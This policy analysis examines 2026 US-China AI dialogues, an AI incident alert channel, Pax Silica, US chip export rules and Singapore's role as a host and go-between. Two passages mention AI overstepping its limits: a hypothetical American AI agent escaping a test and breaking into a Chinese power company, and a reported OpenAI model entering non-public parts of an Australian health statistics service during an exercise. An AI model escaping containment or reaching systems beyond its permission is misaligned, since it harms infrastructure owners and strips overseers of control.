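The first AI dialogue of the new series took place within trade talks just before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported a more positive assessment from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Holding the dialogue within trade talks meant that a finance minister handled AI safety, but it also gave both governments a working channel between senior people who already knew each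 other, which Geneva had lacked.

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China kept to "artificial intelligence".

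The summit brought no major breakthrough, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw value in the working-level contacts it set up. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on such engagement and on crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

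Much of the incident channel was still undefined in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. These details would matter if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a message from Washington would help only if they could understand and believe it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

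### The November round

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would involve the two governments in technical work that Singapore has tried to encourage.

A week later the two countries had still not announced a separate date for the round, EconoTimes reported. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as set for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin column of 24 November on what the two countries should discuss next. Abiri pointed out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and wanted the two countries to turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

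Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi called for more communication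 on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, a much looser commitment.

### Signs of Singapore's influence

Singapore hosted none of these meetings. Switzerland hosted the talks in 2024, the leaders met in each other's countries in 2026, and they planned to meet again in Miami in December. Xinhua's announcement of the dialogue and the incident channel mentions only the two governments.

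Singapore's one form of contact that came closer to government than the conferences was a three-way exchange in August 2026 between Singaporean, American and Chinese officials and experts. Including officials helps with the main weakness of the contributor lists. The exchange took place a month before the September talks, but the timing doesn't show that anyone carried a proposal from one to the other, so Singapore's role is best counted as hosting.

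The subjects of the conferences and the official talks overlap. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first item it listed was a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major" one. The second was rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. The revised Consensus calls for research on both subjects. It also urges the leaders of the main AI powers, who were due to meet that year, to agree to share information and work together on research.

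Still, the same ideas were available elsewhere. Several AI companies already had risk thresholds, and the United States and the Soviet Union had set up crisis lines during the Cold War. Better evidence of influence would be an official who credited the Singapore meetings, a negotiator who attended them, or a definition that the two governments copied from the Consensus.

玉渊谭天 does offer some support for the general idea of a go-between. For the preview, the account spoke to participants in "track two" dialogues (unofficial talks between experts) and to third-party organisations that move between the two countries. It does not name the organisations, and they may be private groups, which can do this work without help from Singapore's government.

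### Whether direct talks need a third party

Direct talks have clear advantages. Only the two governments can order their agencies to respond to an alert or decide which of their secrets to reveal. An incident channel has to be fast, and passing a warning through Singapore would add delay and another place where it could leak. If American and Chinese testers begin exchanging methods, as Bessent proposed, they won't need a conference to meet. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel and a dialogue within months, while two years of scientific meetings had produced a research agenda.

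One reason to involve a third party is that the official dialogue lapsed after Geneva. The present dialogue owes a lot to the good relationship between Trump and Xi. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Scientists who meet every year can keep such a habit going when relations between the governments are bad. The Singapore meetings have some record of this, since the second brought in more Chinese companies than the first.

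Technical groundwork would also help. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could get in the way. The Consensus makes a very similar argument about mutual interest. Officials who have to define a serious loss of control in a few days of talks could save time by starting from definitions that scientists from both countries have already discussed. Those scientists could meet elsewhere, but Singapore's government is willing to pay for the meetings, and scientists and companies from both countries have been willing to come.

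A two-country channel also leaves out others whom an accident might affect. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records on individual patients. An alert from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Cases like this are a good reason for the wider incident reporting that Prime Minister Wong proposed in October, and for at least discussing a UN convention, whether or not the United States and China keep talking.

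The direct talks have made groundwork more pressing, because officials must now define the terms of those talks. This need favours Singapore as a host and perhaps as a link between the two countries on standards. It does little to support a role for Singapore as a mediator, since the two governments started talking without one. For the conferences to matter more in Washington, the US government would have to take part, most obviously through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with Singapore on testing.

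## Whether Singapore can stay open to both powers

One argument against Singapore as a go-between is that neither power will trust it with anything sensitive if each suspects that the other has leverage over it. Singapore's data centres depend on American chips, and some of its researchers want the best American models. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of those models for more than two weeks, and in November it announced new controls on chips bound for Singapore. Chinese officials can reasonably expect Singapore to give way if Washington pushes hard enough, so they may discount any proposal that reaches them through it. American officials can point to Singapore's trade with China, and to the allegation that a Singaporean company helped Chinese firms get chips they could not buy at home.

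Several writers support parts of this argument. Gideon Rachman considers smaller nations dangerously dependent on the two powers. Shay Wester and Brendan Kelly, in a ChinaFile article cited by Faye Simanjuntak (2026) of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argue that Southeast Asia's balancing act is getting harder. Simanjuntak is more sympathetic to Singapore and thinks its choices make sense as hedging. These views don't settle whether the argument applies to AI safety, because a country can depend on one power and still be useful to both.

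### Two rival coalitions

On 12 December 2025, Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington with Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Chng Kai Fong, a senior civil servant in Josephine Teo's ministry, represented Singapore. The ministry described the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

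In the full text, which appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" various things but accept no deadlines, payments or penalties. The text's political direction is clearer, as the signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They also seek to build and use only information networks that such countries do not control.

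The declaration doesn't name China, though Simanjuntak thinks the implication is obvious. Read literally, its passage on networks is hard to reconcile with Singapore's policy of letting mobile operators choose their own 5G equipment. Singapore can keep the policy because the declaration isn't binding, but an American official could quote the passage to object to it.

Singapore expected something in return. The signatories promised to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025), the computing professor Atreyi Kankanhalli suggested that membership would give Singapore a say in the group, protection against supply shocks and access to the latest AI. Her colleague at the National University of Singapore, the economist Ruben Durante, called the country "precisely the kind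 of 'trusted node'" that Washington wanted for its supply chains. Two months later, Teo used the same phrase to mean a place that any supplier could trust. Durante's narrower meaning is the one that would worry Beijing.

The government has said little about what membership involves. In January 2026 the MP Louis Chua asked what Singapore was contributing, which of its companies were involved and how the government would measure success. In its reply, MDDI (2026) cited "mutual benefit" but did not name any contribution, company or target.

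Pax Silica has since grown to 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. In June 2026 the coalition issued a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised as committing signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that all the coalition's members signed. Three months later Singapore joined the declaration led by Finland and Norway in favour of binding oversight of frontier models. A government can hold both positions if it wants light rules for most AI and firm ones for the most capable systems. Finland and Norway are also Pax Silica members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so they too had backed both texts.

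China's rival offer is its proposed international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Chua and another MP, Neo Kok Beng, asked in September 2026 where Singapore stood between the two. In a reply published by MDDI (2026), Teo confirmed that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other work with China and other international AI initiatives. She said it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons", because the initiatives start at different times and serve different purposes. In her view, the whole relationship with each partner is what matters. She mentioned the dialogues with each power and a new AI commission at the International Telecommunication Union, which she had joined along with American and Chinese members.

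The government's main answer to the sceptics is that its overlapping memberships are deliberate, and that critics who see a contradiction in them misunderstand their purpose. This is reasonable, but the memberships are not yet balanced between the two powers. Singapore signed Pax Silica on the day it was launched, but there was still no public sign of a decision on WAICO when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong visited Beijing in November, which would have been an obvious occasion to announce one. Joining an organisation usually involves more than signing a declaration, which may explain the delay. Another possible explanation is that Singapore leans towards Washington on technology and would prefer not to say so.

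Simanjuntak offers a third explanation: Singapore signed Pax Silica as a low-commitment way to avoid overcommitting to China. Singapore's economy leans towards China and its security towards the United States, whose forces can use its air and naval bases. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singaporean research institute, 66.3% of respondents from Singapore said they would choose China over the United States if forced to pick, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The strategy works only if Beijing also sees signing as a small commitment, but critics in China have described Pax Silica as a bloc for shutting others out of advanced technology.

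### Megaspeed and the chip rule

The United States has blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country, as the US Commerce Department confirmed in guidance described by CM Trade Law (2026). But until November 2026, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could legally rent time on chips that someone else owned, in data centres in Singapore or Malaysia.

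Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, brought this to public attention. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is accused of something more serious than renting: channelling over US$7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). The company denies wrongdoing. When Indonesian officials raided its subsidiary there, they found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests they were never installed. The case became a political scandal in November, after reports about ties between Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

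On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule that addresses both chip smuggling and the rental of computing power. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within those countries. Large data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to offer computing power to companies based in China.

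The rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication and exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if they meet reporting requirements. This will create a two-tier market, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Amazon could equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor would have to apply for one. Data centres will also have to check who ultimately owns their customers. A narrow exemption covers online retailers and social media companies, such as TikTok's local operations. The Commerce Department has warned that it could impose wider trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

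Joining Pax Silica did not win Singapore better treatment. Eleven months after it became a founding signatory, the United States put it under the same licensing requirement as Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, none of which had signed by the middle of 2026. The timing suggests that the requirement was not mainly meant as a message to Singapore. Trump was leaving for his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, and the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). If the United States gave Singapore little thought, that is hardly more reassuring for a country that wants both governments to listen to it.

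The government responded by defending its reputation and asking for exceptions. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reported Teo as saying that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it wanted "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

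The home affairs ministry made its own complaint on 12 November, saying the United States had given little help with Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. The authorities had been investigating the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. Teo discussed the case in Washington that same week with the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau. The two sides promised to keep talking but disclosed no next steps, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026).

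On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need additional licences to sell to them and will probably not get them. The next day Prime Minister Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," though he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. Singapore was sharing information and working out a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026).

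The prime minister's distinction is useful because Singapore can prosecute Megaspeed under its own law if the company lied on a customs form, without taking a view on whether China should have the chips. Sharing information is harder to present as neutral. The two governments are trying to establish who ended up using Megaspeed's chips, and the answer could lead to American penalties on Chinese companies. Beijing objects to the export controls themselves, and may see little difference between enforcing them and helping the United States enforce them.

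### The order on Anthropic's models

The chip rule gives companies 90 days to prepare, but the order on Anthropic's models came without notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

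Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the order's controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). But other countries had seen how quickly they could lose access. India asked Washington for reassurance that access would not be cut off again, Simanjuntak writes, and European leaders used the episode to argue for relying less on American models. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnership with the United States instead.

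Singaporean MP Kenneth Tiong asked the government whether the country needs access to frontier models, how it would secure that access, and how far behind the frontier it could acceptably be. MDDI (2026) answered in July that such models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small share of demand and capable models are already available for most other work. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and said it would work with multiple providers. It did not say how long a lag would be acceptable.

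This is a sensible answer for a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, but a weaker one for AI safety. The dangers of the newest models are the least understood, and a tester without access to them can study only older ones. Diversification also depends on who the providers are. Contracts with three American companies protect Singapore if one of them fails, but not if Washington restricts all three. Chinese models would protect against that, as would open-weight models that Singapore had already downloaded, though open-weight models lag some months behind the best closed ones.

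Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian countries could bargain together for advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. She rates their chances as poor because the countries with the most to offer, such as Indonesia and the Philippines with their minerals, can get better terms alone. Singapore will have the chance to try this when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

### What Singapore agreed with China

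Wong began a four-day visit to China two days after Washington announced the chip rule. He met Xi in Shenzhen and Premier Li Qiang in Beijing. The most important result for AI safety was that IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had finished mapping their AI governance frameworks to each other, as Yew reported.

This fills much of the largest gap in Singapore's work on standards, the lack of a published mapping to a Chinese framework. Two of the academy's staff members contributed to the Singapore Consensus. The academy can't promise that a regulator will accept evidence gathered in Singapore, but its work on Chinese technical standards makes it about as close a counterpart to NIST as Singapore was likely to find.

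The practical benefit is that a company working in both Singapore and China might avoid doing the same compliance work twice. An American company could in principle trace a NIST requirement to its Singaporean equivalent and from there to a Chinese one. It would need to be careful, because some of the matches between NIST's framework and AI Verify are loose, and a second loose match on the Chinese side would compound the error. The most useful next step would be for IMDA to put all three frameworks in one table, so that companies don't have to match the requirements themselves.

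Wong and Li welcomed the mapping and discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety. They also talked about using AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The two countries launched negotiations to upgrade their free trade agreement, which may come to cover the digital economy.

Singapore's ASEAN chairmanship came up in its talks with both powers that month. After Teo met Landau, the State Department said it wanted to advance "shared digital and technology priorities" through the chairmanship. Singapore's foreign ministry said Li and Wong discussed closer cooperation during the chairmanship. Neither account includes a demand that Singapore drop its ties with the other power. This fits the government's claim that it can work with both, but the evidence is modest because public statements after friendly meetings rarely contain demands, and Singapore itself wrote the account of the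 meeting with Li.

### Neutral, or acceptable to both

The sceptics are right that Singapore isn't neutral. It lets American forces use its bases, it signed Pax Silica, and it is helping Washington trace chips. Teo describes the country's policy as "pro-Singapore" and doesn't claim that it is neutral.

But a go-between can be acceptable to both sides without being neutral. The North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore in 2018 even though he knew that US warships docked there. Each side only has to think that a venue, a test or a messenger serves it better than the alternatives. That judgment depends on the role, so the same pressure can rule Singapore out of one role and barely affect another.

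Hosting is the least exposed of Singapore's roles. A scientist from Beijing does not need an export licence to discuss how to monitor AI agents, and a Huawei employee contributed to the 2026 Consensus despite American restrictions on the company. The chip dispute gives neither government an obvious reason to keep its researchers at home. Rival coalitions are a bigger threat to hosting. If China moved its safety meetings into WAICO and expected its institutes to attend those, Singapore could lose half of its guests through no fault of its own.

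Work on standards can also continue despite a good deal of hostility, as long as it involves only documents. IMDA and its Chinese counterpart completed their mapping in the same month as the chip rule. Testing actual models is more vulnerable. An order like the one in June would bar Singapore's testers from the newest American systems, because the testers are foreign nationals. The chip rule could also complicate any plan for a secure facility in Singapore where American and Chinese developers could run their models through the same tests. Offering a Chinese company time on advanced chips there might need approval from Washington, which would give the US government a veto over a shared laboratory.

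Singapore's ability to mediate suffers the most. Beijing treated American chip controls as part of the AI problem when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, and Singapore is now a party to that dispute. It is negotiating with Washington for its own chips while it investigates companies that may have supplied Chinese customers. Chinese officials could suspect it of softening their messages to Washington to protect its access to chips, and American officials could wonder what else had reached China through Singapore. Singapore might still carry a message on something narrow, such as how to report an accident involving an AI agent, but neither government has much need for an intermediary now that they have a direct dialogue.

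The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against a role that Singapore's ministers have never claimed. The roles they do claim depend on overlapping memberships, which can last only while neither power insists on exclusivity. The talks on "trusted access" to American chips may be the first serious test of this. Washington could reasonably ask Singapore to check where the chips go and who uses them. If it also asked Singapore to decline China's invitation to WAICO, or to stop comparing rules with a Chinese state institute, Singapore would have to decide how much access to chips it would give up to stay open to both powers.
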